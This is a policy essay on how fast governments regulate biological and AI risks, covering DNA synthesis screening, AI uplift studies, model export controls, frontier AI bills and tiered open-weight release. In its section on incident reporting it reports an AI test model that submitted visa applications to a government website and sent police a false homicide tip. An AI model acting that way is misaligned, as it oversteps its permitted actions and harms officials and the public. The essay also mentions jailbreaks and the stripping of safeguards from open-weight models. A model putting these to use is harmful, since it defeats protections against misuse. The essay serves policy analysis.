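In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with ties to white-supremacist groups, bought plague bacteria by mail from a commercial collection. Buying them was not a crime, so prosecutors convicted him of fraud. Eleven months after the purchase, in April 1996, Congress ordered the health department to regulate transfers of dangerous organisms. The order was part of an antiterrorism bill that mostly responded to the Oklahoma City bombing, so Harris's purchase alone might not have been enough to prompt it. The regulations took effect in April 1997.

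The rules covered laboratories that sent or received the organisms, but not those that only kept them. Congress closed that gap after the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, which killed five people. The FBI took almost seven years to name a suspect, an Army scientist who already had authorised access to anthrax. He died before prosecutors could charge him.

Congress was much slower when no incident prompted it to act. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, but the United States did not make it a crime for individuals to develop biological weapons until 1990.

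| Prompt | US response | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Convention takes effect, March 1975 | Criminal ban on biological weapons, May 1990 | 15 years 2 months |
| Plague purchase, May 1995 | Law on transferring dangerous organisms, April 1996 | just under 1 year |
| Anthrax letters, September 2001 | Law on possessing them, June 2002 | 9 months |
| Synthetic poliovirus, July 2002 | Crime of making smallpox virus, December 2004 | 2 years 5 months |
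| Synthetic poliovirus, July 2002 | Binding policy on screening DNA orders, November 2026 | 24 years 4 months |

Harris's purchase hurt nobody, so a near miss can be enough to prompt a law if the public hears about it. But two quick laws are a small sample, and both passed partly because a terrorist attack had already frightened Congress.

### Two decades of discussing DNA orders

Biologists routinely order custom-made DNA from companies. Screening these orders means checking whether the DNA matches the genes of a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Screening became urgent in 2002, when scientists at Stony Brook showed they could make poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from a live virus (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). One of the scientists said they meant it as a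 warning.

Some companies acted early. Blue Heron Biotech agreed to test screening software after the anthrax letters, and in 2006 it and six other firms formed a consortium to harmonise their checks and head off regulation they considered badly designed. That June a reporter for The Guardian had a harmless fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London house. In December a federal advisory board recommended mandatory screening standards and said federal research money should go only to buyers who used suppliers that met them. If the board's recommendation marks the end of the recognition stage, the American response divides as follows.

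| Stage | Start and end | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition lag | synthetic poliovirus to the board's advice, December 2006 | 4 years 5 months |
| Legislative lag | the board's advice to the White House policy, November 2026 | 19 years 11 months |
| Implementation lag | the policy to its full application, October 2027 | 11 months |
| Enforcement lag | begins when the duties apply | not yet begun |
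| Effect lag | begins when the duties apply | not yet begun |

More than four-fifths of the time to full application therefore came after the government's advisers had recognised the problem. In Virginia, most of the time before the deepfake law applied went to recognising the problem.

Part of the delay was technical. Scientists disagreed about which sequences were dangerous, and checking false alarms required expensive experts while the price of DNA was falling. A government working group set up in 2007 preferred voluntary guidance because it would be easier to update and would not need a regulator. The guidance came out in October 2010. Officials began a review in 2018, let it lapse, restarted it in 2020 and finished it in 2023.

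Voluntary screening also seems to have worked well enough to reduce the pressure for a law. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute found that compliance was widespread. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened their orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. The long delay therefore did less damage than its length suggests. But voluntary action by the largest companies helps less against biological weapons than it did against deepfakes. Fewer people saw the videos after Reddit and Pornhub banned them, whereas an attacker may need only one careless DNA supplier.

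Politics caused the last part of the delay. In 2024 the Biden administration made nucleic acid synthesis screening a condition of federal research funding, with the first requirements due to apply on 26 April 2025. If that framework counts as the adopted rule, the legislative lag falls to 17 years and 4 months. Nine days after the due date, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months. Meanwhile, researchers who looked up ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* found only a notice that a new version was coming.

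Congress acted much faster on smallpox. In December 2004 it criminalized making the virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years, when making it from synthetic DNA was still very difficult. This is the best American example of legislating before a harm was possible, but the law was poorly drafted. It covered any virus that shared 85% of smallpox's gene sequence, which arguably included the virus used as the smallpox vaccine. DNA companies worried that they could commit a serious crime by filling an ordinary order, and the advisory board recommended repeal two years later.

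### Where the rules stand in late 2026

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, which Britain currently has; conditions on public funding, which the United States is introducing; and mandatory regulation, which the EU has proposed.

The White House issued the American policy on 5 November 2026. Anyone with federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and have every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) screened. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers declared their own compliance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening services, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy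 for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that a researcher who violates the policy can lose all federal funding for up to five years, and that the violation can count against the whole institution. It adds that nothing requires suppliers to screen orders from private buyers, though some may screen everyone for convenience. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

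Experts interviewed in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026) welcome the policy, with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money it needs. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy applies only in the United States and does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use. She sees screening as only one tool among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural epidemics.

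Bills that would cover every American supplier are pending in both the House and the Senate, where Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced theirs in January 2026. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June calling for mandatory screening, as did leaders of companies that make the DNA (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). So the regulated industry, security hawks in both parties and the AI companies all want roughly the same law, but Congress has still not passed it. Federal activity on screening has increased, from three actions between 2006 and 2018 to 18 since 2022 by Mehta and Hopkins's count, but most of the 18 were reports, letters and bills.

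The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, published in October 2024, lists AI among the developments that may make misuse more likely. Suppliers can ignore the guidance without penalty. Ministers were considering a screening law in August 2026, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act in December 2025. The act would bind every business that sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027, so the EU could have the widest rule of the three even though it started last.

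### How much AI adds

There would be little reason to hurry if AI models gave a would-be attacker no more help than the internet does. In 2024, the US government's NTIA reported that no existing model, open or closed, provided uplift on biological weapons tasks over information already online. Findings since then differ depending on whether a novice is working at a computer or in a laboratory.

AI models help novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, giving them up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts using the internet on three of the four task sets that the experts had attempted. The models alone often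 did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the full benefit of the models.

The best evidence on whether AI helps novices with laboratory work is a null result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading AI models. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were turned off. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks, without being taught the techniques. Together, the tasks model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence, in this case a virus widely used in gene therapy.

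Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the experiment by how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Because there were only nine successes in total, the results are consistent with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

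The secondary results lean slightly towards a benefit. The success rate for growing cells was 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

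The two studies can both be right, because answering a hard question correctly takes different skills from keeping cells alive for weeks. The models also often gave participants wrong sequences and reagents on one of the harder tasks. But the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute has since found that newer models answer biology questions better but still struggle to complete a DNA design task from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). Repeating the trial with late-2026 models would be more useful than running new question-and-answer tests.

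Developers acted without waiting for such a trial. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* reports that Claude Opus 4 raised people's performance 2.53-fold in Anthropic's own test on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. In May 2025 the company released the model under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections, because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was. Two months later OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent, which it classed as "High" capability in biology.

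Those protections don't carry over to open-weight models, because users can remove them. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training offers limited protection, because others can retrain the model on it later. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, quoted by NTIA, reported that within a month of the release of Evo, a biological model with published weights, other people had retrained it on data about a type of virus that infects humans. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers retrained them to be as capable as possible in biology. The retrained models were still weaker than the company's closed model o3 and only slightly better than other open models.

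That test is reassuring about gpt-oss but is weak evidence about stronger open models released since. Estimates for cyber skills and general ability put open models four to twelve months behind closed ones. If the gap is similar in biology, anyone has been able to download a rough equivalent of Claude Opus 4 for at least six months.

### Recognising a harm before it happens

Lawmakers acted on sexual deepfakes once the number of victims had grown too large to ignore. Biological attacks are so rare that they show no similar trend, and if safeguards are working, no such trend will ever appear.

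Near misses could prompt action in place of victims, but people tend to hide them or fail to notice them. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a secret Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop. It made nobody ill, partly because the group lacked expertise, and neighbours complained only about the smell. Police learned that the spray was anthrax after the cult's 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway.

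Modern governments can also miss illegal laboratories. In January 2026 police and the FBI raided a house in Las Vegas and found laboratory equipment and bottles of unknown liquid. The Counterfactual links the house to the operator of an illegal laboratory in Reedley, California, where officials had found thousands of vials of biological material three years earlier. Officials had known about possible Las Vegas connections since 2023 but found the second site only after a separate tip. Neither discovery proves that anyone planned an attack, but both show how long a private laboratory can operate when most oversight depends on federal funding.

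Even a catastrophe might not reveal whether AI had contributed to it. Years after covid-19 appeared, scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether it came from an animal or a laboratory. If the origin of an engineered epidemic were as unclear, governments could spend the first months arguing about it, and they might never find out that someone had used an AI model on their own computer.

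There is a good case that the response to biological weapons would be faster, because fear of them has often led people to act early. The smallpox law and the AI companies' 2025 precautions both came before the danger. In July 2026 the White House published a policy on dangerous research. According to the head of the National Institutes of Health, quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), one of its principles is that some research is too risky to pursue. That October, MI5's director general warned that AI could change the biological threat, and eleven days later the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments (Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026)).

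Most of these early actions needed the agreement of only a few people. A company can protect its own model, and a government can fund a laboratory or attach conditions to its grants. Binding every private DNA supplier requires a legislature, and legislatures moved quickly in 1996 and 2002 in response to recent events. Fear seems to shorten the time it takes to recognize a danger, perhaps to nothing, but the record on DNA screening suggests that it speeds up lawmaking much less.

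The effect lag is a problem even for a rule that works, because nobody can observe the epidemics it prevented. Supporters of screening therefore have to measure something else. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. These targets are sensible and far easier to check than a fall in an already small risk.

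### The risk in the three scenarios

The table applies the formula for rare catastrophes to the same three scenarios as before. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts estimated the yearly risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists, and the table uses both figures. The last column assumes that the rate starts at 0.3% and doubles every year.

| Scenario | Lag | Constant 0.3% a year | Constant 1.5% a year | 0.3% and doubling yearly |
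|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 month | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Middle | 2 years 9 months | 0.8% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Slow | 7 years 5 months | 2.2% | 11% | 52% |

A rule on DNA or on model weights would realistically follow either the middle scenario or the slow one. If the hazard rate is constant, the risk in the slow scenario is about 2.7 times that in the middle one. The higher constant rate gives about five times the risk of the lower one. Over the slow lag, a rate that doubles every year gives 24 times the risk of a constant 0.3% rate.

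Over a long lag, the risk therefore depends most on how fast the hazard rate grows, which is also the input with the least evidence. Yearly doubling for seven years is an extreme assumption, since it would bring the rate to about 50% a year. If the rate doubled every three years instead, the risk in the slow scenario would be 5.7%. Over the first two or three years, the starting rate matters about as much as its growth.

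Evidence on uplift can narrow the range a little. If the yearly risk rises in proportion to novices' chance of success at a typical laboratory task, the top of Hong and colleagues' interval, 2.62 times, would raise it from 0.3% to about 0.8%, roughly half the experts' higher figure. But this estimate treats mid-2025 models as current and ignores the possibility that AI helps trained biologists more than novices or encourages more people to try. The experts' figures could also easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

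It is also unclear when the delay began. If it began with the synthetic poliovirus of 2002, the American screening policy will have taken over 25 years to apply in full. Over that period, a constant annual risk of 0.3% gives a 7% chance of catastrophe, and an annual risk of 1.5% gives a 32% chance. If the delay began in May 2025, when Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out dangerous uplift, the policy will have taken 29 months, slightly less than in the middle scenario. Even then, private buyers will still be able to order from a supplier that does no screening.

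## Which parts of the response can be completed before harm occurs

Much of the work done in the years after the first sexual deepfakes could have started before anyone was hurt. While a danger is still hypothetical, a government can test models, write a regulator's powers into law, hire the regulator's staff, and agree with hosting sites and foreign police on who will do what. It can punish attackers and measure whether the harm is falling only after attacks have begun.

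For each stage of the response, the table lists the preparation that could shorten it, a recorded delay that suggests roughly how much time could be saved, and the preparation's main drawback.

| Stage | What governments can prepare | A comparable delay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | tests before release, and a duty to report incidents | 13 months before a deepfake bill appeared in Virginia | companies must open unreleased models to outsiders |
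| Legislative | a power already in law, with a written trigger for using it | 11 months from the TAKE IT DOWN Act's introduction to its signing | officials can misuse the power |
| Implementation | a regulator with staff and working tests | 12 months before US platforms had to remove images | salaries in years when little happens |
| Enforcement | agreements with hosting sites, suppliers and foreign police | nine and a half months to San Francisco's first judgment | lawful users lose some access |
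| Effect | defences, such as software fixes and vaccines | still running for deepfakes | money, much of it for attacks that never come |

The time saved by completing each part of the response early can't simply be added together, because the parts depend on each other. The power to block a model is of little use if nobody has tested the model, and if nobody has that power, testers can only publish a warning.

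### Finding out sooner

Testing shortens the time it takes to recognize a danger, because testers look for a dangerous ability before an attacker uses it. Incident reports can catch some of what tests miss, but an episode in autumn 2026 suggests that requiring them saves less time than one might hope.

On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Police in Philadelphia also said they had received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model. The company had discovered the incidents in late September, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). It took roughly four months to notice the first application and about two more weeks to report it. A duty to report at once would have removed only the two-week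 delay. The four-month delay depended on how closely the company watched its own models, which is harder to require by law than prompt reporting.

The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared the next day that reporting was "not optional", but did not say what would happen to a company that did not report. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. One of its leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, will build a system for companies to give early warning of hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

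Outside audits are also planned, but they are voluntary. In September, six developers signed a White House pledge on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

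Incident reports will mostly concern closed models, because a developer can report only what it can see. For open-weight models, nearly all the early warning has to come from tests before release.

### A power that took hours to use

A government that already has the legal power to act does not need time to pass a law. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The department allowed selected partners back two weeks later and lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

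The Commerce Department acted under export-control law, which lets it impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without public consultation. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter, one of them a section of a 2018 act on technologies essential to national security. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

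The two sides disagreed about whether the danger was real. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that could help people carry out cyberattacks, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. No published standard existed that could have settled the matter.

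R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that this amounted to compulsory approval, with no published criteria, of models from a company the administration was already fighting. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The objection is good, but it applies only to how officials used the power. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with safeguards against political favouritism.

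A pre-agreed trigger would provide some of that protection. It sets out a test, a result and a consequence in writing before anyone knows which company will reach the result first. For example, a law could forbid a developer to publish the weights of any model that at least doubles novices' success at a set laboratory task. The trigger would settle the argument about standards before a model reached the result, but it would also be rigid. A badly chosen test would miss the danger, and developers might learn to keep their models' scores just below the threshold.

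Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July proposal under which the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. This would save time with a closed model, but an emergency order would come too late for a model whose weights had already been published.

Export controls have the same limit. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models have so far avoided the licence requirements because nobody can contain them after publication.

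### Rules written before a catastrophe

Legislators have already written several rules without waiting for an AI-enabled catastrophe. The EU changed its draft AI Act in 2023 to cover generative models (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*). California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

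| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirement | Can the government block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with "systemic risk" | in force | test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents | yes |
| California's SB 53 | in force | publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | no |
| New York's RAISE Act | signed, applies from January 2027 | publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | no |
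| FRONTIER Act, revised | bill | evaluation by independent organisations | yes |
| MONITOR Act | bill | government approval before release | yes |
| SAFE AI Act | discussion draft | government testing and binding safety standards | yes |

The EU's rules are the furthest along, but legislating early did not remove the delay in putting them into effect. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, the duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission could fine companies for breaking them only from August 2026. The duties also cover open-weight models that pose a systemic risk. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice encourages safeguards before these models are released, clear documentation, and warnings to people who build on them.

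The state laws mainly shorten the time it takes to recognize a risk. They do not exempt open-weight models, but California's law relies on the company's own safety framework. If that framework allows the company to publish risky weights, the state learns about the risk but can do little to prevent the release.

The three federal proposals go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The strongest, the SAFE AI Act draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

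Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. In that time, at the pace METR measured, the length of task AI can complete could double five times, and open models could close a gap of four to seven months two to four times. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but it would do less about published weights than any other part of the act. Testing before release, which could prevent the publication of a dangerous model, would be subject to the 18-month wait.

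The same test applies to the other two bills. Either could prevent the publication of dangerous weights if it counts publication as a release and the decision comes before it. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement suits open-weight models better than a power to act once a danger is evident.

None of the three is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act took only seven weeks to go from a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, to a bill, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. But by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, as the first version of the TAKE IT DOWN Act did. Even if the next Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on its first day, most of it would not apply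 until July 2028.

A federal law could also undo some of the preparation that states have already done. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it would override those laws. The three current proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

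### Staff, lists and agreements

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, argues that a law requiring evaluation before release can be enforced only to the extent that CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, has the capacity to keep up with every major release. If CAISI can't keep up, the government must either delay every developer or let models through without evaluating them.

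The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would rely on independent verification organisations, so the government would not have to hire everyone itself. But that industry hardly exists yet, and companies that pay their own examiners may get lenient ones. The Institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent, since the United States has only about five leading developers. Companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of December, which might help the private option get started. Hiring government testers now would remove at least some of the 18 months from the SAFE AI Act's timetable, but the government would be paying specialists whose powers Congress may never approve.

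Lists of exempt organisations take less work to prepare. When Commerce partly reopened Mythos 5 in June, it named the organisations that could use the model without a licence. If the list had existed beforehand, those organisations might have kept their access, including any that were using the model to find flaws in their own software. A list favours large, well-connected organisations, so somebody has to decide how a small hospital's supplier gets on it.

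Agreements with intermediaries could speed up enforcement. The operation against CFAKE, for example, used an existing treaty. A model-hosting site could similarly agree in advance on who may request a removal, what evidence they must supply and how fast the site must act. For dangerous weights, an agreement to withhold a model until its test results arrive would do more. However, such agreements make private companies gatekeepers, and Reddie warns that their commercial incentives do not necessarily match the public's interests.

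### Tiered release and the marginal-risk reply

Tiered release is a way to decide about weights before the decision becomes irreversible. Under this approach, how openly a developer may release a model depends on what tests show it can do. Evaluators first set thresholds for particular threats, such as help with a cyberattack or with making a pathogen. The developer then tests the model and must also retrain it to remove its safeguards, because users will do the same. A model below the thresholds can come out with its weights. A more dangerous one needs extra safeguards first, and the developer might share the most dangerous weights only with verified users for approved purposes, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel suggest in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

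If it worked, tiered release would do more for open-weight models than any other measure here, because recognition and the decision to act would both come before publication. The delay need not be long. Z.ai spent two weeks on safety evaluation of GLM-5.3, and extra tests delayed OpenAI's gpt-oss models by a few weeks. Setting the thresholds is the harder problem. There is no common standard, so one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one with minimal evaluation.

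Opponents of such limits reply that a restriction needs proof of marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Kapoor and colleagues used this comparison to judge open models. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since blocking a model from which attackers learn nothing new burdens honest users and protects nobody.

OpenAI used a version of the argument for gpt-oss. After its retraining tests, it concluded that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, open or closed, and published the weights. Özcan and colleagues object to this comparison because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose every new open model makes an attack 5% more likely to succeed than the best one already available, and regulators accept each because 5% is small. After ten releases, an attack is about 63% more likely to succeed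 than at the start (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63).

Comparing an open model with closed ones also makes the open model look safer than it is. An open model is more dangerous than an equally capable closed one, because the closed model's provider can spot an attacker and cut them off.

A fixed baseline, such as what a person could do with the internet alone, would prevent the gradual drift. But it would also lead regulators to block a model even when an equally capable one is already on thousands of computers, which achieves nothing. It seems sensible to use the fixed baseline to decide when to strengthen defences, and the moving baseline to decide whether a particular release is worth blocking, while keeping track of the increases that earlier decisions allowed.

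The disagreement is then over who bears the burden of proof. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial left open whether AI helps novices or hinders them. On that evidence, a law requiring proof of added danger would allow a model's release, while one requiring proof of safety would block it. Putting the burden on the regulator seems fair when a harm grows gradually and leaves time for correction. It is much harder to defend for an engineered epidemic, particularly when publication can't be undone.

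Stable Diffusion shows how a marginal-risk test can go wrong. People could already make fake nudes with DeepNude and Photoshop when the model came out, so a tester who asked only whether it made a new kind of abuse possible could have answered no. A useful test also has to measure how many more people could commit the abuse and how little effort it would take them.

### Where early rules go wrong

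Legislators who act before a harm occurs have to guess what form it will take. Congress did so with smallpox in 2004 and defined the virus so broadly that the definition arguably covered the vaccine. Minnesota's nudification law has been challenged in court over its breadth, even though it addresses a harm that was already known.

A definition can also be too narrow. In the July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) from the U.S. House of Representatives, "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Because the risk only has to be foreseeable, the law could apply before anyone is hurt. But it would not cover thousands of small frauds or sexual deepfakes, however many people they hurt. Early rules like this prepare for disasters that would get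 a quick response anyway, and do little about harms spread across many people, which governments are slowest to notice.

The burden on open research is real but hard to measure. Open weights let researchers test models independently, and let schools, start-ups and governments use tools that they could not otherwise afford or control. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run, but that figure covers software in general, and there are few studies of open-weight models. Tiered release should be less of a burden than a general ban because most models would fall below the thresholds. A small developer would still have to pay for the tests, unless a public body ran them for free.

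The greatest weakness of any US rule on publishing weights is that it would have little effect on Chinese companies, which make the leading open models of 2026, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The EU can regulate any company that offers a model on its market, but it can't stop someone from downloading the weights elsewhere. A rule that China also enforced would be far more effective, and Özcan and colleagues think the Chinese government might one day restrict open releases to protect its own strategic interests. Restrictions made for that reason could leave out some of the models that worry other countries.

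Release rules come too late for models whose weights are already public, so the useful preparation for those models is defence. Hospitals and small firms will need public money for much of this work, and a government can start funding it before settling any of the arguments about open models.
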